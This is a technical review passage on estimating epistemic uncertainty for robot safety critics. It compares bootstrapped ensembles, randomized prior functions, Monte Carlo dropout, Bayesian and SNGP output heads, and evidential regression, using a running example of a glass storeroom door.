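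*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) compares plain and bootstrapped ensembles on 11 points along a line. The ten on the left have the value 0, and the one on the far right has the value 5. The plain ensemble fitted all the points and showed almost no uncertainty anywhere. The bootstrapped ensemble became uncertain to the right of the data, because some members had never trained on the 5. To the left of the data, where all the nearby values were 0, it stayed almost certain however far it extrapolated.

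A few recorded failures change the picture. If $k$ of $N$ steps are failures, the chance that one member's resample contains none of them is

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^{N}\approx e^{-k}$$

The members disagree about the danger if some of them have trained on a failure and others have not. For an ensemble of five, the probabilities are:

| Failures in the record | One member's resample has none | Some of the five have none, others have at least one |
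|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 89% |
| 2 | 14% | 52% |
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3% |

When the data contain a single crash, resampling usually splits the ensemble, because some members train on the crash and others don't. This is a reasonable response to thin evidence, and the split becomes less likely as crashes accumulate. But the disagreement that resampling causes is highest with one crash and disappears with none, even though the evidence is thinnest then.

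Only failures of the relevant kind count towards $k$. A record with hundreds of wall collisions still has $k=0$ for failures involving a storeroom door that never opened. The unit of resampling also matters. With a fixed-horizon classifier, one crash can produce several unsafe training examples, one for each starting point within the horizon. If there are six, a member that draws examples individually misses them all only 0.25 per cent of the time, so the ensemble appears to be trained on far more evidence than one crash provides. Drawing whole runs avoids this problem, and Osband and colleagues assigned data by episode for their 2016 value functions.

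Storing safe and unsafe steps separately, as Ju and colleagues do, does not solve the problem either, because if the unsafe store is empty, there are no unsafe steps to balance against the safe ones.

### Randomized prior functions

An ensemble that has never had a failure in its data needs some other reason to predict one. Osband and Van Roy (2015), in *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration*, supplied it by mixing artificial data into the record before resampling. For a critic, that would mean inventing crashes and deciding where to put them. The 2018 method of Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer avoids this choice. It gives each member a second network with random weights that never change, the prior function $p_m$, and adds its output to that of the trainable network $f_{\theta_m}$:

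$$\hat{Q}_m(s,a)=f_{\theta_m}(s,a)+\beta\,p_m(s,a)$$

The scale $\beta$ sets the strength of the prior. Training adjusts only $\theta_m$, but the loss applies to the sum of the trainable network and the scaled prior. Suppose the record is entirely safe and one member's scaled prior is 0.4 in the open corridor. Its trainable network must then learn to return −0.4 there, so returning 0 everywhere no longer fits the data. Each member has a different random function to cancel and can learn to do so only from recorded steps. Away from those steps, the cancellation is imperfect and the members disagree, even if no crash has ever occurred. In a critic that outputs a probability, the designer can add the prior to the logit, as Dwaracherla and colleagues did in their classifiers.

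For linear models with Gaussian noise, training members in this way on noisy copies of the data produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of weights given the data. For deep networks, the evidence comes from experiments on exploration. In one test, an agent had to move right at every step of a chain to earn any reward, and each move right carried a small penalty. On chains of up to 60 steps, only the ensemble with prior functions scaled well, with learning time growing roughly as the cube of the length. In another task, which was to swing up a hanging pole with a small penalty for moving the cart, no method without prior functions ever earned a positive reward.

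These agents had never found a reward and needed to suspect that one existed, much as a safety critic with no failures in its data needs to suspect that failure is possible. However, an explorer that suspects a reward in the wrong place only loses time, whereas a critic that fails to suspect a danger can cause a crash. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested predictions more directly. They found that ensembles with prior functions did about as well as plain ones when judged on one input at a time, but much better when judged on several inputs together. Joint predictions can distinguish chance from ignorance when single predictions can't. For example, a fair coin and a coin that has either two heads or two tails both give a 50 per cent chance of heads on one toss, but the second coin will land the same way on every toss.

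One of the method's weak points is the scale $\beta$. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) describes it as the designer's prior belief about the uncertainty, so a larger $\beta$ produces a larger spread. In the pole task, small values left the agent motionless, and the effect of large values took longer to fade.

The shape of the random functions also affects the spread. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues found in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) that the usual random networks are nearly linear over the range of the data. A trainable network that cancels such a function on two clusters of data also cancels it in the gap between them, so the spread collapses there. Random sums of cosine waves kept the spread high in the gap, but the designer must choose how quickly the waves vary, and distance between inputs must be a meaningful measure of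 similarity. For camera images it often isn't, so a smooth random function gives nearly the same value to a closed glass door and an empty corridor.

In temporal-difference training, the prior appears in both the prediction and the target, so the trainable network in effect learns from a distorted cost, $c_t+\gamma\beta p_m(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})-\beta p_m(s_t,a_t)$. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that the noise from these prior terms destabilised the value estimates. On a simulated pole task, using separate networks for the reward and for the uncertainty made the ensemble's spread a better guide to both unfamiliar states and actual errors.

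None of these repairs helps at the storeroom door. Every ensemble member has learned to cancel its prior there after training on thousands of harmless passes, so the spread of their predictions is close to zero.

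## Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty with a single trained critic, whereas an ensemble of five critics requires five training runs. The robot runs the critic many times on the same input, switching off a different random part of it each time, and measures how much the output varies.

### Leaving dropout on

Dropout is an older method for reducing overfitting, the tendency of a network to fit accidents of its training data. At every training step, dropout keeps each hidden unit with probability $p$ and otherwise sets its output to zero. It usually divides the remaining outputs by $p$ to keep the average signal the same. Training then favours weights that work with many different subsets of the hidden units. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, so the network returns one fixed prediction per input.

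In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving dropout on after training. The robot passes the current state and action through the critic $T$ times, each time with a new random mask that determines which units are on. It then computes the mean and variance of the $T$ outputs, as it would for the members of an ensemble.

The original method also adds a constant to the variance to account for noise in the outcome. The constant is the same for every input, so it does not help single out the glass door.

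In an early test, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii and examined their predictions far beyond the last training date. With dropout off, a network returned a nonsensical value with no indication of uncertainty. The value was still nonsensical with dropout on, but the predictions varied widely.

### The Bayesian argument

A Bayesian treatment of a network starts from a prior distribution over its weights $\omega$ and updates it to a posterior, $p(\omega\mid X,Y)$, given the training inputs $X$ and outputs $Y$. A prediction is uncertain if it varies a lot between weights drawn from the posterior. Computing this posterior exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ from a chosen family. This distribution is fitted to minimize its Kullback–Leibler (KL)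 divergence from the posterior, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Gal and Ghahramani chose the family so that drawing weights from $q$ is the same thing as running the network with a random mask:

$$W_i=M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(z_i),\qquad z_{i,j}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

Here $M_i$ is the ordinary trainable weight matrix of layer $i$, and each $z_{i,j}$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. Fitting $q$ means minimising

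$$-\int q(\omega)\log p(Y\mid X,\omega)\,d\omega+\mathrm{KL}\left(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\right)$$

The first term measures how badly the masked networks fit the data, and estimating it with one random mask per example gives the usual dropout loss. The second term keeps $q$ near the prior and, when the prior is Gaussian, reduces approximately to weight decay. On this account, training a network with dropout and weight decay already fits $q$, so the only remaining step is to sample from it.

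The derivation assumes dropout before every weight layer, a prior with a known length-scale $l$ (roughly, how quickly the function may vary), and outcome noise with a known precision $\tau$. It also requires the weight decay $\lambda$ and the number of examples $N$ to satisfy $\tau=pl^2/(2N\lambda)$. Under these assumptions, dropout training minimises the distance between the distribution defined by dropout and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered Bayesian model of functions. The derivation doesn't bound this distance, so even the closest distribution dropout can represent may be far from the posterior.

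### A spread that ignores the amount of data

Osband objected in 2016 that dropout measures a fixed randomness chosen by the designer, and not the ignorance that remains after training. A critic with one fitted weight $w$ and an input of 1 is enough to show this. Each pass returns $wz/p$, which is $w/p$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The mean is $w$, and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma=|w|\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

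For $p=0.7$ this is $0.65|w|$. The formula doesn't include the number of training examples, so the spread is the same whether the weight was fitted to ten data points or ten million. If $w$ were an average of measurements with noise of standard deviation 1, its standard error would be 0.32 after ten measurements and 0.0003 after ten million.

Osband and colleagues proved in their work on randomized priors that, with a fixed dropout rate and weight penalty, training any network on a thousand copies of the dataset gives the same dropout distribution as training on one copy. Adjusting the weight decay to $N$, as the Bayesian derivation prescribes, does not fix the estimate. In a linear network of $d$ units, the ratio of spread to mean is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(dp)}$ for any weight penalty, so the designer sets it by choosing $d$ and $p$. With 100 units and $p=0.7$, the spread is always 6.5 per cent of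 the mean.

For a safety critic, the factor $|w|$ may do more harm than the missing $N$, because a weight near zero produces almost no spread even if no data ever trained it. Suppose one hidden unit responds to the faint reflections of glass. No recorded image activates it, so only weight decay acts on its outgoing weight, shrinking it towards zero. At the glass door the unit becomes active for the first time, but switching it on or off barely changes the output, so the risk estimate and the spread stay about the same as in the open corridor. An exact Bayesian calculation would give a wide spread at the door, because a weight without data keeps its whole prior distribution.

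The same factor ties the spread to the prediction. In a linear critic, a low risk estimate comes with a low spread, even though that is when the robot needs an independent warning. If the critic outputs a logit, the one-weight model instead has no spread at a risk of 0.5, where the logit is 0, and a spread of about 2.5 at a risk of 0.02, where the logit is −3.9. Deep networks combine many weights, so their spread depends less closely on the prediction.

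Temporal-difference training adds a difficulty of its own. Let a critic's random prediction have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let its target have mean $\mu_Y$ and standard deviation $\sigma_Y$. If the two are independent, as they are when each uses its own mask, the expected squared error is

$$(\mu-\mu_Y)^2+\sigma^2+\sigma_Y^2$$

This is smallest at $\sigma=0$, no matter how uncertain the target is. Even if the spread were high at the glass door, training would push it down one step earlier, where the robot still has room to brake. Osband and colleagues showed that the problem persists even when the approximating family contains the true posterior. Ensemble members that train on their own targets avoid this problem, and so do fixed-horizon classifiers.

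### Learning the dropout rate

Defenders of the method reply that the rate should not be fixed. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, notes that lower dropout rates give lower uncertainty and that larger networks call for higher rates, so designers have to tune the rate to the network and the data. They usually train with several rates and keep the one that best predicts held-out data. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) point out that this is impractical in reinforcement learning, where every episode adds data and would require another search. They also concede much of the objection, acknowledging that with a fixed rate a network can reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which they call a degeneracy.

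Concrete Dropout learns the rate by gradient descent together with the weights. An on-off mask has no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with a smooth random variable that is nearly always close to 0 or 1. Writing $r=1-p$ for the probability of dropping a unit, the loss then includes a term for each layer of $K$ units, proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{l^2(1-r)}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2-K\,\mathcal{H}(r)\right],\qquad \mathcal{H}(r)=-r\log r-(1-r)\log(1-r)$$

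The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is largest at $r=0.5$, so the entropy term pushes the dropout rate towards 0.5, most strongly in wide layers. Random masks also worsen the network's fit to the data, which pushes the rate towards 0. The entropy term has the factor $1/N$, so the push towards 0 becomes relatively stronger as data accumulate.

Gal and colleagues tested this on noisy points along a straight line. The learned rates were near 0.5 in all layers with 10 points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the spread was also smaller with more points. In a simulated task of balancing a pendulum on a cart, the rates and the spread of a learned dynamics model also fell from episode to episode. The agent matched the reward of an agent whose rate was set by hand to 0.1.

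Learning the dropout rate only roughly addresses the complaint about the amount of data. By the one-weight formula, lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.2 halves the spread, while a standard error would shrink by a factor of 32 between 10 and 10,000 points. A full network's spread can fall faster because its weights change too. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate improves the approximation as data grow, but note that nothing guarantees how quickly it improves or how close it comes to exact inference.

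Learning the dropout rate does not solve the problem of the untrained weight. Each layer has one rate for all inputs, so training on another 10,000 images of plaster walls can lower the rate for the glass door as well as for the walls. A weight of zero also has no spread under dropout, whatever the rate.

### Whether the method is Bayesian

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, criticize the approximating family itself. If each of $P$ weights is either on or off, the dropout distribution $q$ puts all its probability on at most $2^P$ versions of the network. They fitted a model with ten weights to noisy data from a known function. Dropout produced 1,024 candidate functions, which did not include the true function and so gave it zero probability. The exact posterior is continuous, and its KL divergence from the dropout distribution was infinite. The divergence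 was between 0.8 and 4.2 for Gaussian approximations.

*Variational Bayesian Dropout Pitfalls and Fixes* raises a related problem with the derivation. When the dropout distribution and the posterior are mismatched in this way, the quantity that training supposedly minimises is ill-defined. Gal and colleagues get a finite value for it by restricting the prior to a grid of discrete weights.

Giving the exact truth zero probability need not make a flag unreliable. An ensemble of five critics almost certainly excludes the true risk function too. The flag depends on whether the candidates disagree on the inputs that should be flagged, and here Le Folgoc and colleagues have a stronger point. All the dropout candidates are copies of one fitted set of weights with some entries set to zero, and the data never change the probabilities of the masks. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest reading dropout as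 a prior under which many weights are zero, combined with a single best estimate of the remaining values. The variation between passes then comes from that prior, which leads back to Osband's objection.

### Tests under shift

In recent tests, dropout has been somewhat useful for ranking errors and less useful for detecting inputs that differ from the training data. Tangsali and colleagues trained networks to predict air flow over one style of car body and tested them on two others. The task is engineering simulation rather than control, but it allows a direct comparison of Concrete Dropout with a five-member ensemble. On the style closer to the training data, dropout separated new from familiar cars with an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, and the ensemble scored 0.56. On the more distinct style, dropout scored 0.65 and the ensemble 0.88. Dropout's pressure errors on that style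 were 18 per cent larger than on familiar cars, but the spread of its predictions was only 3 per cent larger.

Within each car, however, the dropout spread identified the places with large errors about as well as the ensemble did, with rank correlations of about 0.56 and 0.55. The spread was far too small, so intervals meant to contain 95 per cent of the true values on familiar cars contained 51 per cent. Multiplying the spread by factors of 3.6 to 5.0, fitted on separate data, corrected this. In contrast, *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) reported that intervals from learned dropout rates covered the true result in all five held-out simulations of a bumper beam. Those designs varied smoothly along a few dimensions, which is a much easier test than a new kind of car.

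For robots that must decide whether to act or defer to a fallback, using dropout instead of a single-pass score may make little difference. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, compared 30 dropout passes, a three-member ensemble and scores from a single pass without dropout on classifiers of human activity. When thresholds were set so that each method acted equally often, dropout agreed with the single-pass entropy score on at least 97.8 per cent of decisions on one dataset. Moving the threshold had a much larger effect, changing the collision rate from 7 to 35 per cent in a simple navigation simulation. These results held only for classifiers that were already fairly accurate, and detection of activities absent from training remained near chance.

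A larger shift is easier to detect, but dropout can still lag behind simpler scores. In *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (2026), a classifier of body movements was tested on data from real gyms. Dropout separated the gym data from the familiar data with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.98 for a three-member ensemble and 0.94 for the highest class probability from one pass. The classifier got more than 99 per cent of the gym examples wrong, and raising the number of passes from 5 to 30 did not make its confidence more useful. More passes only measure the variation caused by the masks more precisely. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) found in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* that this variation stayed nearly constant even where training data were missing.

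### One network, many passes

Designers still choose dropout because it is easy to add. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) calls it a standard baseline that needs no change to the training pipeline and can turn an existing network into an uncertainty estimator, although it often underestimates epistemic uncertainty. Dropout is also easy to combine with other methods, and Kahn and colleagues used it with bootstrapping in their collision predictor. Djupskås and colleagues found that pooling dropout networks trained from different random seeds gave a wider spread where data were missing, but this gives up the advantage of training only one network.

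Monte Carlo dropout requires extra computation in operation because each estimate needs several forward passes. Tangsali and colleagues used 20 passes per case for dropout and five for the ensemble. Under idealised assumptions, an estimate of the standard deviation from $T$ samples has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2(T-1)}$, or 16 per cent for 20 passes, so a state near the threshold may be flagged at one moment and not at the next. A filter that compares ten candidate actions with 20 passes each needs 200 evaluations per decision, or 2,000 per second at ten decisions per second.

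Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can run in parallel, which helps if the robot carries suitable hardware. Designers can also restrict dropout to the last layers, so that the robot processes the camera image once and repeats only those layers, which need less computation. This departs from the Bayesian derivation, and the spread cannot reflect anything missing from the image features. Shithil and Liu cite the delay from repeated passes as a reason to build a critic that outputs both risk and uncertainty in a single pass.

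## Bayesian and evidential output heads

A robot that makes ten decisions per second would ideally get both a risk estimate and the uncertainty in that estimate from one pass through one network. A Bayesian head calculates the uncertainty from a stored summary of the training data, while an evidential head learns to predict it, just as the critic learns to predict risk.

### A distribution over the last layer

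Most critics end in a linear layer. The layers before it turn the state and action into a feature vector $h(s,a)$, and the output is the weighted sum $w^\top h(s,a)$. A Bayesian head keeps the earlier layers fixed and puts a Gaussian distribution on $w$. Before any data arrive, every weight has mean 0 and variance $\sigma_0^2$. If each recorded target $y_i$ equals the true value plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$, Bayes' rule has an exact solution, called Bayesian linear regression:

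$$\Lambda=\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}I+\frac{1}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_ih_i^\top,\qquad \bar w=\frac{1}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}\Lambda^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_iy_i,\qquad \mathrm{Var}\left[w^\top h\right]=h^\top\Lambda^{-1}h$$

Here $h_i$ is the feature vector of recorded step $i$, and $\bar w$ is the mean of the updated weights. The precision matrix $\Lambda$ grows along the directions of the recorded feature vectors, so the weights' variance shrinks there. In directions orthogonal to all of them, the weights keep their prior variance.

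Suppose a critic has two features. The first is 1 in every corridor image. The second responds to reflections from glass and is 0 throughout the record. With 1,000 recorded steps, $\sigma_0^2=1$ and $\sigma_\epsilon^2=0.01$, $\Lambda$ is diagonal with entries 100,001 and 1. In the open corridor, where $h=(1,0)$, the variance is $1/100{,}001$ and the standard deviation is about 0.003. At the glass door, where $h=(1,0.5)$, the variance is about $0.00001+0.25$ and the standard deviation is about 0.5, so a threshold of 0.1 on the standard deviation flags the door. The mean of the second weight is still 0, so the risk estimate at the door is as low as in the corridor, and dropout would give this weight no spread.

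The targets $y_i$ do not appear in $\Lambda$, so a record with no crashes leaves as much uncertainty at the door as one with hundreds. The members of a bootstrapped ensemble trained on no crashes, by contrast, tend to all predict no risk. In temporal-difference training, ignoring the targets is a drawback because each one counts as another observation, even if it is computed from a wrong estimate for the next state. The variance therefore falls as steps accumulate, whether or not the targets are right.

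Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar (2018), in *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks*, put this kind of head on a value function for Atari games. They applied Bayesian linear regression to the network's 512 features, with separate weights for each action. The main extra computation was periodically inverting a 512-by-512 matrix, which took less than a second. The agent explored by drawing weights from the distribution and acting on them. In almost half of the games, it needed fewer than about 5 million steps to match an agent with an ordinary last layer. They also proved that agents of this kind learn efficiently, but the proof assumes a value function that is linear in known features. The Atari agent's features kept changing, and it recomputed $\Lambda$ only at intervals. High scores also don't establish that the variance was high in the right states.

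A critic that classifies stretches as safe or unsafe has no such exact solution. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the best weights and takes its width from the curvature of the loss. For a yes-or-no output and a prior variance of 1, the form that Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) use in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* becomes

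$$\Lambda=I+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,h_ih_i^\top$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the predicted risk. Confident predictions add little to the precision. If a single feature of size 1 represents the storeroom door and the critic predicts a risk of 0.002 on each of 3,000 passes, the precision is about 7 and the logit has a standard deviation of 0.38. At a spot where half of 3,000 passes ended in a collision, the standard deviation is 0.036. The difference makes sense, because 3,000 passes without an accident leave open how rare accidents are. But every equally quiet stretch of corridor gets the same value, so the head cannot single out the storeroom door.

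### Feature collapse

The example with two features works because the network has a feature for glass, but training may not produce one. Without it, the feature vector is $(1,0)$ both at the door and in the corridor, so the head gives both the same variance whatever the prior or noise level. This problem, which *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls feature collapse, is the main weakness of Bayesian heads.

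Collapse can also be partial. If the reflections raise the second feature only to 0.05, the standard deviation at the door is 0.05, which is below the threshold. A larger prior variance would raise the standard deviation above the threshold, but then which faint novelties the robot responds to would depend on the designer's choice of prior.

### Networks that preserve distance

Liu and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by making the network preserve distances between inputs. Their condition, called bi-Lipschitz, is that for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$

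$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\le L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The lower bound keeps different inputs from receiving the same features, and the upper bound keeps small disturbances from changing the features much. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which compute $x+g(x)$. If no $g$ can stretch a distance by more than a factor $\alpha<1$, a network of $B$ blocks satisfies the condition with $L_1=(1-\alpha)^B$ and $L_2=(1+\alpha)^B$. Spectral normalisation keeps $\alpha$ small by estimating the largest stretching factor of each weight matrix during training and scaling the matrix down if the factor exceeds a limit.

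The method, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), also changes the output layer. It passes the features through 1,024 random cosine functions and applies the Laplace approximation to the weights on their outputs. The result approximates a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty rises towards a fixed maximum as an input's features move away from those of the training data. In a toy problem with two moon-shaped clusters, SNGP gave high uncertainty to points far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes, whereas ensembles and dropout gave those points low uncertainty.

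Liu and colleagues then trained classifiers on photographs from ten classes and tested how well the uncertainty separated these from house numbers and from photographs of other classes. The scores are average precision:

| Method | House numbers | Other photographs | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 3.9 ms |
| Dropout, 10 passes | 0.971 | 0.832 | 27.1 ms |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.964 | 0.888 | 38.1 ms |
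| Gaussian process layer only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 5.6 ms |
| SNGP | 0.990 | 0.905 | 6.3 ms |

SNGP beat the ensemble in about a sixth of the running time. Most of its advantage over the ordinary network came from the output layer. Spectral normalisation added only 0.014 and 0.018, though it added about 0.05 with classifiers trained on 100 classes. DUE, the method of *On Feature Collapse*, combines the same constraint on the features with a different approximation to the Gaussian process. It detected house numbers better than all the other single-pass methods in its comparison.

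The guarantee behind these methods is weak. With ten blocks and $\alpha=0.5$, $L_1$ is about 0.001, so the network may still shrink the difference between two inputs a thousandfold. The input difference is also small at the glass door, since most of the image is the same as in an empty corridor. Liu and colleagues argue that preserved distances usually reflect meaning rather than raw pixels, but the condition doesn't ensure that a door counts as a large difference.

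### Better features and more heads

Recent work suggests that the quality of the features matters more than their spacing. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) tested a detector made of 32 linear outputs trained towards zero on familiar feature vectors. A large output marks a direction that familiar features rarely take, which is close to what the variance of a Bayesian head measures. The detector used features from classifiers trained on five classes of photographs. With a small classifier of 82 per cent accuracy, it had an AUROC of 0.22 for house numbers, so it usually rated them as more familiar than the familiar photographs. With a stronger classifier of 94 per cent accuracy, the AUROC was 0.79. The AUROCs for five new classes of photographs were near chance with both classifiers, at 0.45 and 0.52. This test is harder and closer to the case of a new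 object in a familiar building.

Part of the problem was that the score depended on the size of the outputs. A score that used only their direction raised the AUROC on new classes by 0.16 to 0.18 for every network. The variance $h^\top\Lambda^{-1}h$ also depends on size, since halving the feature vector cuts the variance to a quarter. An unfamiliar input that barely activates the network can therefore get a lower uncertainty than a familiar one. Cosine features like those in SNGP largely remove this dependence.

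Designers can also replace the single distribution with many linear heads on the same features and use their spread. Such heads tend to learn nearly the same function, so Gillis and colleagues penalized correlations between their activations. Compared with a penalty that only kept the heads' weights apart, this raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.892 to 0.912 on one network and from 0.922 to 0.946 on another. On new classes, the AUROC rose by 0.015 on the weaker network and hardly changed on the stronger one. The heads recovered a little under half of a full ensemble's variance on familiar images. But more varied heads cannot undo feature collapse, because they all receive the same features.

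A distribution over all the weights would let the features vary too. Raina and Schmah (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, using 500 networks sampled from such a distribution. They measured mutual information, the part of the predictive uncertainty that comes from disagreement among the samples. After training on 5,000 handwritten digits, mutual information separated pictures of clothing from digits with an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.79 for the label entropy of an ordinary network. After training on 5,000 photographs, its AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.79 on four sets of new images, while the ordinary network's entropy scored between 0.83 and 0.96. Sampling 500 networks also loses the advantage of output heads, which need only a single pass.

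### Learning to predict the evidence

An evidential head has no precision matrix. In *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019), the last layer returns four numbers for each input. They define a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution over the unknown mean $\mu$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$ of the target (the original calls the first number $\gamma$, which here already stands for the discount factor):

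$$y\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2),\qquad \mu\sim\mathcal N\left(m,\frac{\sigma^2}{\nu}\right),\qquad \sigma^2\sim\Gamma^{-1}(\alpha,\beta)$$

The prediction is $m$, and $\nu$ acts like the number of observations that support it. The other two numbers describe the noise: $\alpha$ reflects how much evidence there is about its variance, and $\beta$ sets its scale. Both kinds of uncertainty follow directly:

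$$\underbrace{\mathbb E[\sigma^2]=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}}_{\text{aleatoric}},\qquad \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=0.01$, the epistemic standard deviation is 0.01 when the network outputs $\nu=100$ and 0.32 when it outputs $\nu=0.1$. Whether the robot flags the glass door therefore depends largely on the network's output for $\nu$ there.

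For each recorded step, training minimises

$$\mathcal L_i=-\log\mathrm{St}\left(y_i;\,m_i,\,\frac{\beta_i(1+\nu_i)}{\nu_i\alpha_i},\,2\alpha_i\right)+\lambda\,|y_i-m_i|\,(2\nu_i+\alpha_i)$$

The first term measures how well the head fits the target. It uses the Student-t distribution that results from averaging over the possible means and variances. This distribution is a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian, and its three parameters are the centre, the squared width and the degrees of freedom. The second term, the evidence regulariser, penalises evidence in proportion to the prediction error, so large values of $\nu$ and $\alpha$ add more to the loss when the error is larger. Amini and colleagues note that $\lambda=0$ makes the head overconfident and that a high $\lambda$ inflates the uncertainty.

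Both terms apply only to recorded steps, which do not include the glass door, so no part of the loss trains the network to output a low $\nu$ there. The network extrapolates $\nu$ from familiar images just as it extrapolates the risk, and it can be wrong about both. A Bayesian head becomes uncertain if the door activates a new feature strongly enough, but an evidential head can respond to the same feature with any value of $\nu$. The regulariser is also weak in temporal-difference training when the critic underestimates the risk at both this step and the next. The target is then too low as well, so the error $|y_i-m_i|$ is small and the regulariser barely penalises high evidence.

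Even so, the method did well in its first tests. Amini and colleagues trained it to estimate depth from 27,000 indoor images. The method's calibration error was 0.033, compared with 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for dropout, and its uncertainty was clearly higher on outdoor driving scenes. They say one advantage is that training needs no unfamiliar examples.

### Uncertainty without a correct answer

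Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, found that training with this loss determines the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic variances but not the split between them. The Student-t distribution depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. With $\alpha=2$, the settings $\nu=100,\ \beta=1.98$ and $\nu=0.01,\ \beta=0.0198$ give the same distribution and fit every target equally well. The first setting gives an aleatoric variance of 1.98 and an epistemic variance of 0.02, and the second reverses these values.

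The regulariser breaks the tie by pushing $\nu$ towards 0 wherever there is any error, whatever the data. Useful values appear only because training stops before $\nu$ reaches 0. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on noisy points from a cubic curve and found that errors in the first rounds of training largely determined how low $\nu$ ended up. The epistemic estimate therefore tracked how quickly the network had learned each region. On this curve, the early errors were probably largest at the edges of the data, which may be why the uncertainty kept rising beyond them. The estimated standard deviation of the noise was also wrong, peaking at about 0.7 when the true value was 3. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) takes these results to mean that the method's success is likely an artefact of optimisation.

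The trouble extends to evidential classifiers, which predict a distribution over probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, explain it with a coin. Suppose a head must state how likely each possible bias of the coin is, and its loss is the average loss over those biases. For the usual losses, betting everything on the observed share of heads is at least as good as spreading the bet. The best head is therefore completely certain after ten tosses, or after one. A regulariser that rewards spread prevents this, but its weight $\lambda$ then sets the level of uncertainty. They measured uncertainty on a scale from 0 for complete certainty to about 10 for complete ignorance:

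| Weight $\lambda$ | After 10 tosses | After 1,000 tosses | After 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

With the two larger weights, uncertainty falls as tosses accumulate, as it should, but the designer's choice of weight determines how certain the model is after 100,000 tosses. Bengs and colleagues trace the problem to a missing training target. A model can learn the probability of a crash from recorded outcomes, but no recorded step has a label for how uncertain the model should be about that probability.

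Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, trained an ordinary network on 100 freshly drawn datasets and used the variation in its predictions as a reference in place of that label. The evidential estimates differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no data, and changing $\lambda$ by orders of magnitude did not fix this. They describe the regulariser as setting an uncertainty budget for the training points as a whole, regardless of how much uncertainty the data leave. However, networks trained on 100 datasets without a glass door could all be confidently wrong there, so the reference can also be wrong. A mismatch with the reference also does not prove that a head would miss the door.

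### Ranking without a scale

A robot that only compares the uncertainty with a threshold does not need its exact value. Meinert and colleagues make this defence themselves, arguing that a heuristic that ranks inputs well is still highly valuable if high uncertainty simply leads the system to reject a prediction and ask for human supervision. Jürgens and colleagues likewise suggest that detecting novel inputs needs only a ranking, which would explain why evidential methods do well at it. Shithil and Liu's evidential critic compares its uncertainty with a threshold set on held-out data.

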